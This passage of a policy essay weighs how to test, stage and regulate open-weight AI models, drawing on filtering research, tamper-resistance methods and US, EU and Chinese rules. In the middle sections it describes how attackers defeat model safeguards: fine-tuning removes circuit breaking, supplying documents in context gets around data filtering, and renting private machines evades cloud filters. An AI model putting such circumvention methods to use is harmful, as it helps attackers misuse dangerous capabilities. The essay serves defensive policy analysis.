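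However, seeing little misuse during the hosted stage is weak evidence that the weights are safe to publish. An attacker who knows that the weights will be released in a month has good reason to wait for a copy that nobody monitors, so the people caught misusing the hosted version will mostly be impatient or careless. The hosted stage gives the developer more reliable information about honest users, because they have no reason to hide.

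Thinking Machines acknowledges that defenders need to work with capable models to build defences, but that each expansion of access under its plan also adds people who could misuse the models. The company wants the stages to move quickly so that what defenders learn is still relevant when the next model arrives.

The policy doesn't specify how much evidence would justify the next stage or who would judge it. It also hasn't been publicly applied to a difficult case, because Thinking Machines published Inkling after concluding that the model added little to the risk from existing open models. The company sells hosted fine-tuning through a service called Tinker, so it could profit from keeping a model at that stage. It could address both the unclear standard and this possible conflict of interest by announcing, before testing a model, which results would move the model to the next stage and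 which would hold it back.

### What people lose without the weights

Some advocates of open models object that partial access is not openness. They are right about the term, but how much this matters depends on what a user wants the weights for.

| What a user may want | Hosted service | Hosted fine-tuning | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try the model on real work | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adapt it to a language or trade | Only through instructions | Yes, within the developer's rules | Yes |
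| Keep data on their own machines | No | No | Yes |
| Choose among competing suppliers | No | No | Yes |
| Study the numbers inside the model | Rarely | Rarely | Yes |
| Keep using it if the developer withdraws it | No | No | Yes |

While the model is available only as a hosted service, a start-up that wants a good programming assistant loses little except the lower prices that competition brings. A hospital that can't send patient records to another company gets nothing from the service and would have to stay with an older open model. Researchers who study a model's internals would also have to wait, unless the developer let them work on its own machines.

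Partial access also leaves the developer in control of a powerful model, which is what many supporters of open weights most want to avoid. The developer could reduce that problem by committing to release the weights once other open models were equally capable, because withholding them would then do little to stop attackers. At the current capability lag, that might take only months. The commitment should exclude rival models that nobody has tested, or one careless release would trigger all the others.

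For cybersecurity, a developer can also share the vulnerabilities a model finds without releasing the model. Alongside GLM-5.3, Z.ai announced Open Source Shield, a programme to audit selected open-source projects, and released OpenVuln, a service that scans code for vulnerabilities. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program needs a list of its flaws more than a 753-billion-weight model that few volunteers could run. The developer would have to check that the person asking for the list maintains the code, since an attacker would want it too. Sharing findings would preserve much of a dangerous model's value to defenders, though it would not have helped Hugging Face analyse its break-in.

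### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A developer might still be able to publish the weights if the model had never learned the dangerous material, because an attacker would have to teach the model that material from scratch.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this idea on biology. A program first flagged documents that contained at least two terms, such as "pathogen", from a warning list. More than 90% of the documents were not flagged. In some versions of the filter, a small language model then read part of the flagged text and restored what seemed harmless. The strictest version skipped this step and removed every flagged document, more than 8% of the total. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

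The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on filtered or unfiltered data. They measured dangerous knowledge with harmless questions on related subjects, so that nobody could learn from the test how to make a weapon. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original multiple-choice test, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also used a second format in which the model could not compare the answers, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

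O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the protection would last by training the filtered models on a large amount of the kind of text they had removed. Their longest attack ran more than ten times as long as the safeguards added after training had withstood, and substantial protection remained at the end. This is the best published evidence that a protection can survive the release of the weights. But each attack took less than a day on two chips, which would cost under $100 to rent at $2.50 per chip-hour. The result is encouraging for protection against casual attackers, but it provides little evidence about an attacker with millions of dollars to spend, like the one OpenAI imagined for gpt-oss.

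The models were also small. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights, and larger models can learn more from less text. *Open Technical Problems* leaves open whether they need more thorough filtering. OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss had little apparent effect. Developers rarely publish how much text they removed or how they filtered it, so it is hard to tell why one filter worked and another did not.

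Filtering removes some useful ability, probably more than the phrase "unrelated subjects" suggests. O'Brien and colleagues left virology and medical genomics out of their tests of general knowledge because those subjects overlap with the dangerous material. A model could therefore have become much worse at virology without the tests showing it. *Open Technical Problems*, which O'Brien and Casper also helped write, acknowledges that the filter removed many harmless documents.

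A vaccine researcher could recover some of the lost ability by giving the model the relevant papers, since the filtered models answered questions well when given a passage containing the answer. An attacker could do the same, which limits the protection that filtering provides. O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the right papers could read them without a model. That is partly true, but a novice may need the model to explain them.

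They suggest that closed developers could use this feature by training a filtered model and giving only trusted users a database of the missing material. An open developer could adapt the idea by publishing the filtered weights and running a hosted version with the database for vetted biologists. Most users would then have a model they could download, and the biologists would depend on the developer only for the sensitive part of their work.

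Filtering has to happen before training, so it is too late for a model that has just failed its test. The developer would have to pay to train the model again from the start, and might learn only at the end that the new filter had missed something. Filtering is therefore more useful as a precaution, or as a plan for the next model.

### Why hacking is harder to remove

Dangerous biology is specialised knowledge, much of it in documents that a filter can recognise, whereas hacking is much closer to ordinary programming. To find a flaw, a model has to read code and work out how it handles unexpected input, which is also how a good programmer avoids writing the flaw. A developer that removed everything about software weaknesses from the training data might get a model that wrote insecure programs. *Open Technical Problems* finds that filtering seems to work best on whole fields of science or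 engineering, and lists hacking as an open question because attack and defence draw on the same skills.

GLM-5.3's hacking ability grew through practice during post-training, which a filter on the base model's training documents would not have affected. Z.ai had deliberately included exercises in finding flaws, but according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the model's ability to exploit them grew more than the company intended.

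A developer in Z.ai's position could repeat the post-training without the security exercises and test the result. That would cost far less than training a new base model, so it is a realistic response to a failed test. It might not remove enough of the model's security skill, because the model probably learns some of the same skills from practice on long programming tasks. It would also make the model less useful to defenders, who value GLM-5.3 as a cheap way to scan their code. An attacker with enough money could later train the model on similar exercises, though designing them and checking the answers takes skill, and Z.ai had to use AI agents to build enough of them.

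### Training that resists tampering

Other methods are meant to protect a finished model, so a developer could use them after a failed test. One, circuit breaking, trains the model so that its internal processing gets scrambled when a dangerous subject comes up. In tests by O'Brien and colleagues, it worked about as well as filtering, provided nobody retrained the model.

Retraining the model on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly made circuit breaking ineffective, while the filtered models showed no more knowledge of dangerous biology than before. The researchers also tried teaching models false information about dangerous biology. This had no clear benefit and often made the filtered models score higher on the test.

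Circuit breaking, when added to filtering, stopped models from using dangerous text that someone gave them, which filtering alone could not do. But no combination withstood an attacker who retrained the model and also supplied the dangerous text. These methods make misuse harder, and a regulator should give a developer credit for them only to the extent that testers find that misuse has become harder.

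Modular training might eventually offer a better option. It aims to confine a skill to one part of the model during training, so that the developer can leave that part out of the published version. In his July post for Anthropic, Amodei says recent work on the technique by Anthropic and AE Studio, an AI research and software company, is potentially promising for the safety of open-weight models. He doesn't describe the method or give results.

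If a developer could confine a dangerous skill to a removable part of a model, it could train the model once, publish it without that part and offer the complete version to vetted users. This would be especially valuable for hacking, where filtering the training data is least suitable, but hacking may also be the hardest skill to confine. Testers would need to try rebuilding the missing part from the published weights. If that were nearly as expensive as teaching the skill to a model that had never had it, the developer would have a good case for publishing the reduced version.

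## What do governments require now, and can one country's rule work?

Developers of open-weight models largely decide for themselves how carefully to release them, as Z.ai did when it set its own two-week delay for GLM-5.3. As of December 2026, none of the main rules in the United States, the European Union or China clearly requires a developer to pass a government safety test before publishing a model's weights. The European Union comes closest, because it requires developers of the most heavily trained models to evaluate them, whether the weights are open or closed. The United States has a voluntary government testing scheme that reportedly excludes open-weight models.

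### The American exemption

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but officials were soon deciding which models companies could offer. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) calls this arrangement a de facto licensing system.

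Export controls are poorly suited to restricting open weights because American export rules generally do not apply to published software and technology. A Biden administration rule of January 2025 covered the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted published weights. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May. Officials would probably have to act before an open-weight model was published if they wanted to treat it as they treated Anthropic's.

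The administration settled the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. Conner lists open questions about it, including which models it covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops companies from sharing their models with foreign governments. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

Most of what outsiders know about its treatment of open models therefore comes from unnamed sources. Reuters' *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* (2026) reported on August 4, citing two people familiar with the discussions, that the administration had that day told leading AI companies it would not safety-test open-weight models. Yet CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 six weeks later. Both can be true if the exemption covers the voluntary tests that American developers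 take before release, while CAISI continues to test Chinese models that anyone can download. In that case, the government would be testing Chinese open models, whose release it cannot stop, but not American ones, whose developers it could most easily persuade to wait.

The administration's 2025 AI Action Plan is the best public guide to its reasons. The plan treated open models as a way to get the world to build on American technology, and it let developers decide whether to release them. An American review would also slow American companies that already trail their Chinese competitors in open models, without slowing those competitors.

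MacCarthy wants the review to apply to open-weight models too. The exemption covers the only kind of release that nobody can reverse, so a government that can test only some models before release would have good reason to start with the open ones. A defender of the exemption could answer that closed models are months ahead, so dangerous abilities will appear in them first and testing them gives early warning about later open models. That is a good reason to test closed models, but those tests don't show when a particular open model has caught up.

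According to press reports, the exemption could lapse if open models advance. That would make it depend on capability, but developers could not plan for a threshold they had never seen. Officials might also act too late, since the model that led them to end the exemption could already be on the internet.

Pressure on developers has grown since August. On September 29, AI executives signed an accord on frontier safety with Trump, one of several voluntary measures that *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes. In October, Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Hashim and colleagues report that it has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

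It isn't clear whether that deadline applies to companies whose best models have open weights. OpenAI is clearly a frontier developer and publishes weights, but an audit of the company need not test what an attacker could do by fine-tuning each open-weight model it releases. An American company whose open-weight models are some months behind the frontier might not count as a frontier developer, and a Chinese developer has little reason to comply.

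### What the states require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires any company that has trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and summarize their risk assessments in the report. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the law does not require models to pass any test or let California block a release.

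SB 53 has no exemption for open weights. Its definition of deploying a model includes making it available for others to modify or copy, so it covers publishing the weights. The law makes one allowance. Companies must describe how they protect unreleased weights from theft, but this requirement doesn't apply to weights that anyone can download.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version that legislators passed in 2025 would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This threatened open developers most, because they could not promise to add safeguards after release. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the law close to California's. New York still requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Faster reporting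 helps less with open weights, because the developer may never learn what someone did with a private copy.

Illinois has also enacted SB 315, which the American Enterprise Institute groups with the other two laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes signs of a consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. The value of these laws will depend partly on how officials check what companies publish. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argues that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

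A federal law could cover fewer open developers than state laws do. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the state laws with a federal draft from June, the Great American AI Act. California and New York count any company that trains a large enough model as a frontier developer, regardless of its revenue. The federal draft would have covered only companies with gross revenue above $50 million.

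### Three bills in Congress

Hashim and colleagues counted three serious bills on frontier AI before Congress in early December. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Bill | Who would test or verify | How the government could stop a release | Likely difficulty for an open developer |
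|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary could block an unacceptably dangerous model | Liability for what copies do |
| MONITOR Act | Licensed private organisations | No release without approval | Every covered release waits for a decision |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private organisations | Emergency orders, in the July text | A new risk report when it publishes the weights |

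Hashim and colleagues judge the **SAFE AI Act** to be the strictest, and it is the only one with sponsors from both parties. Developers would have to meet government safety standards, and evaluators would test models before companies used them internally and before release. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the November announcement, describes civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The announcement does not mention open weights. The sponsors released the draft text on December 2, according to Targeted News Service.

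The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If the liability also covered copies that other people had modified and were running on their own machines, a developer of open-weight models would face the problem Meta had with SB 1047. Legislators could avoid this by limiting liability to faults in the version the developer published.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately. If open models stayed four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability, they would match today's best closed models about a year before the testing rules began.

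Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach, according to Hashim and colleagues. It would also end the special treatment of open models, unless the final text exempted them.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the most informative on open weights, at least in its first version, dated July 22. That text gives "releasing a model weight" as an example of a substantial modification, a change in how a developer deploys a model that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A company that had offered a model as a hosted service would therefore have to publish a new transparency report before or when it released the weights. Giving outsiders a model mainly for evaluation would not count as deployment. Both provisions suit a staged release, because testers can have the model early and the developer must reconsider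 the risks before the last, irreversible step of releasing the weights.

However, the bill would cover few open models. It applies only to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and the new regulator could raise that figure but not lower it. Only a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a licensed outside organisation to verify its precautions. Meta would presumably qualify, but most start-ups would not. Because the bill counts the original training as well as any later modification, a small company that lightly retrained someone else's very large model might also be treated as a frontier developer. The regulator would have 180 days to write rules on which modifications matter.

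The definition of catastrophic risk creates another gap because it requires a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. A published hacking model could help a thousand criminals steal $2 million each, $2 billion in total, without any one theft meeting that threshold. FPF notes that the June draft had no single-incident condition.

The text also doesn't settle which baseline to use. One clause covers help with weapons if that help is "not publicly available", which could exclude help that an existing open model already gives. Another clause excludes information that people can find elsewhere, but only if the source is not itself an AI model. A developer would prefer the first reading, which lets it compare its model with existing open ones. A regulator worried about risk building up over many releases would prefer the second,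 which is closer to a comparison with web search.

If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Commerce Secretary could suspend its deployment. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) explains that a provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90, and that each renewal would require a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. A 90-day delay before publication would be useful because the capability lag is so short, but an order issued after publication would not affect copies people already had.

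Earlier federal proposals stalled partly over state law. The July bill would have stopped states from imposing new duties of the same kind. The Senate draft that Stan described in September would place a duty of care on AI companies and would also override state AI laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the June draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but thought its sweeping override of state laws would make it do more harm than good. None of the three bills now under discussion would override stronger state laws.

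Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judges it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thinks it might make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release. That is awkward for Anthropic, which proposed in June to let the government block models. It also fits poorly with the accusation that Anthropic wants the harshest possible rules to hurt open competitors, although large companies can profit from weak rules too.

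Lau and colleagues report that Republican senators blocked attempts in September to fast-track two AI safety bills. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse and would have to be reintroduced to be considered again.

### Europe's partial exemption

The European Union's AI Act applies to general-purpose models that companies put on the European market, wherever the companies are based. A developer must normally prepare technical documentation for regulators and give information to businesses that build on its model. It is exempt from both duties if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, but it must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

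The developer of an open model loses this exemption if the model has "systemic risk", the Act's term for the large-scale risks of the most capable models. The Act presumes such risk if training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, though the developer can argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as having systemic risk, based on factors such as its capabilities and number of users.

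The developer must then:

- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses;
- assess and reduce its systemic risks;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the model against theft and tampering.

These duties apply equally to open and closed models, but they are harder to meet with open weights because the developer has to do most of the work before release. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 gives developers a way to show that they comply. Signatories generally send the Commission's AI Office a report on a model's risks by the time they release the model, but they don't have to wait for approval. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral signed, and Meta refused.

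The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission only gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026. It can now demand access to a model to evaluate it, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Four months is too short to judge how well these powers work on an open-weight developer on another continent.

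A developer can also avoid the law by using a licence that clearly excludes Europe. Under the Commission's guidelines, a business that still builds the model into a product for Europeans takes on the provider's duties. European regulators can then hold that business responsible, but a firm that sells customer-service software may be unable to evaluate a frontier model.

### What China regulates

China's binding rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must follow content rules, and those whose services could influence public opinion must also complete a security assessment and register their algorithms. The rules exempt companies that develop models without offering them to the Chinese public. They therefore cover a chat service run by Z.ai in China, but uploading a model's weights for foreigners to download does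 not clearly count as offering a service to the public in mainland China.

The assessments also concentrate on content, including politically forbidden subjects. A model could meet those requirements and still be very good at writing exploits.

Official guidance goes further than the binding rules. The second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which Chinese standards and cybersecurity bodies published in September 2025, warns that publishing models can spread their faults to products built on them and make it easier for criminals to train malicious versions. But the framework is only advice, and the government has also promoted open-source AI at home and abroad. The framework Z.ai wrote with Concordia AI covers release decisions in more detail, but it is also voluntary.

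In July 2026 Reuters reported that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to Chinese AI models. Such limits could reduce the supply of powerful open weights without requiring any safety test, because a government may want to keep useful technology from its rivals even if the technology is safe.

These rules have large gaps between them. GLM-5.3, the open model whose hacking ability caused most concern in 2026, would probably have fallen through all of them:

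| Rule | Would it have required testing before Z.ai published GLM-5.3? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| American voluntary framework | No | Participation is optional, and open weights are reportedly exempt |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | No | The model was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | No | Same threshold |
| EU AI Act | Probably not | The model was probably below 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so the Commission would have had to designate it |
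| Chinese rules on AI services | Not clearly | They apply to public services in China |

### Would other countries publish the same models anyway?

Nathan Lambert's main practical objection to restricting open weights is that a ban in one country wouldn't stop developers elsewhere from training and publishing the same models. Under a US ban, American companies and researchers would lose access to American open models, while an attacker could still download an equivalent from China.

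This objection is very strong against a ban. A ban would remove harmless models along with dangerous ones, and the country imposing it would bear most of the losses. The ban would reduce misuse only until someone abroad published an equally capable model.

Testing burdens developers less, because most models would pass and be delayed only by the test itself. But the objection still applies to a model that fails. The benefit of holding it back depends on who would have published first. Suppose an American company is ready to publish a dangerous model in March, and a Chinese company will publish an equally capable one in July. An American rule that blocked the first model would give defenders four more months to prepare. If the dates were reversed, the rule would give defenders no extra time, and the American company might still lose customers.

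The second case looks more likely now because, by Raschka's figures, the best American open model is about three months behind the best Chinese one. An American testing rule alone would therefore have caught few dangerous models before attackers could get similar ones.

The order could change suddenly, though. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all have closed models that are better than any open one. If one of them published such a model, attackers would get its capabilities months before Chinese developers could have provided them. Domestic testing would matter most then, and legislators would need to have the rule in place before the company decided whether to publish.

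Lambert's objection also applies only to the power to hold a model back. Defenders can learn from a test what a model can do, which is useful even if a similar model comes out abroad the following week.

### Hosting sites and cloud companies

A government can regulate foreign models to some extent through companies on its own territory, most obviously the sites where people download weights. Hugging Face and GitHub are both American companies, and Congress could require them to withhold any model above a certain capability until testers had examined it.

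A determined person could still download the weights from ModelScope, a Chinese site run by Alibaba. Hosting sites would also struggle to recognise modified copies, because fine-tuning changes the weights. Honest users would face the same obstacles, and many would be less willing than criminals to get around the rules.

Governments may do better to regulate cloud companies, because the largest models need data-centre machines. A law could require any company hosting an open model that had failed a test to filter requests and monitor accounts. It would apply to Chinese models as well as American ones, and most customers could keep using the affected models.

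An attacker could avoid those filters by renting bare machines and installing the model privately. The cloud company usually can't see what runs on them, and hospitals and banks depend on that privacy. The Biden administration proposed in 2024 that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers. Identity checks would make an attack easier to trace, but they would not show whether a customer renting a few chips was analysing medical scans or writing malware.

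Skilled criminals could get around these obstacles by using a false identity or a cloud company in another country, but some less skilled ones would find that too much trouble. The obstacles will become less effective as smaller models improve.

### Testing foreign models without permission

The SAFE AI Act would put American evaluators inside AI companies, but Z.ai doesn't have to let them into its offices in Beijing. American testers can still examine its models once the public can use them. CAISI, for example, published its assessment of GLM-5.3 twenty days after the weights came out.

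They can be quicker when a developer offers a hosted version before publishing the weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3. A well-funded agency could prepare tests in advance and run them on the hosted version to estimate the model's abilities before the weights were released. The results would be less reliable than those from testing the weights, because testers could not retrain the model and the hosted version might have filters that hid some of its abilities.

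Early results could not stop the publication, but they could help software makers decide which flaws to fix first and cloud companies decide which models needed filters. They might also influence Z.ai, which wants foreign businesses as customers and could lose sales after a public finding that its new model would help anyone break into networks. Such a finding would have little effect on a developer that did not care about foreign customers or whose government was willing to cover its losses.

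Post-release testing needs money and staff more than new legal powers. The American exemption would not prevent it, judging by CAISI's work on GLM-5.3. A government could therefore start with it while legislators debated stronger rules.

### An agreement with China

Only a government with authority over a developer can reliably make it wait before publishing. Amodei therefore thinks that testing has to be global and that an agreement with China is both necessary and possible.

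China has its own reasons to want a testing requirement. A criminal can use GLM-5.3 against a hospital in Shanghai as easily as one in Chicago, and an engineered virus would spread across borders. Z.ai's decision to delay GLM-5.3 suggests that at least one Chinese developer sees some value in caution. The Chinese government was reportedly considering limiting foreigners' access to models. If it can do that, it can presumably also require companies to have models tested before release.

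Under a modest agreement, two governments might each test their own developers' most capable open models before publication, using methods both had accepted. Neither would have to hand over unreleased weights. Compliance would be unusually easy to check, because each side could download the other's published models and repeat the tests. Governments have no comparable way to check promises about models that a rival trains in secret. But they would discover a violation only after the weights were public, so the agreement would depend on each side having something to lose by breaking it.

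The two governments would also have to agree on what counts as dangerous. Detailed hacking and biology tests can reveal what a government knows about weapons and about weaknesses in its own systems, so neither may want to share its best tests. They could start with public tests such as ExploitBench, although developers might train for them.

Cooperation is easier between allies, as when CAISI and UK AISI tested Kimi K3 together. But Conner asks whether the unpublished American framework restricts companies from sharing models with other governments. If it does, it could hinder cooperation even between allies.

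A treaty between the United States and China would not bind developers in other countries, but it would cover those that now publish the strongest open models. Europe already requires evaluations of models above its own threshold, so its developers would have less to object to than most. The more immediate obstacle is US policy, because American negotiators could hardly ask China to test open models before publication while their own government exempted American ones.
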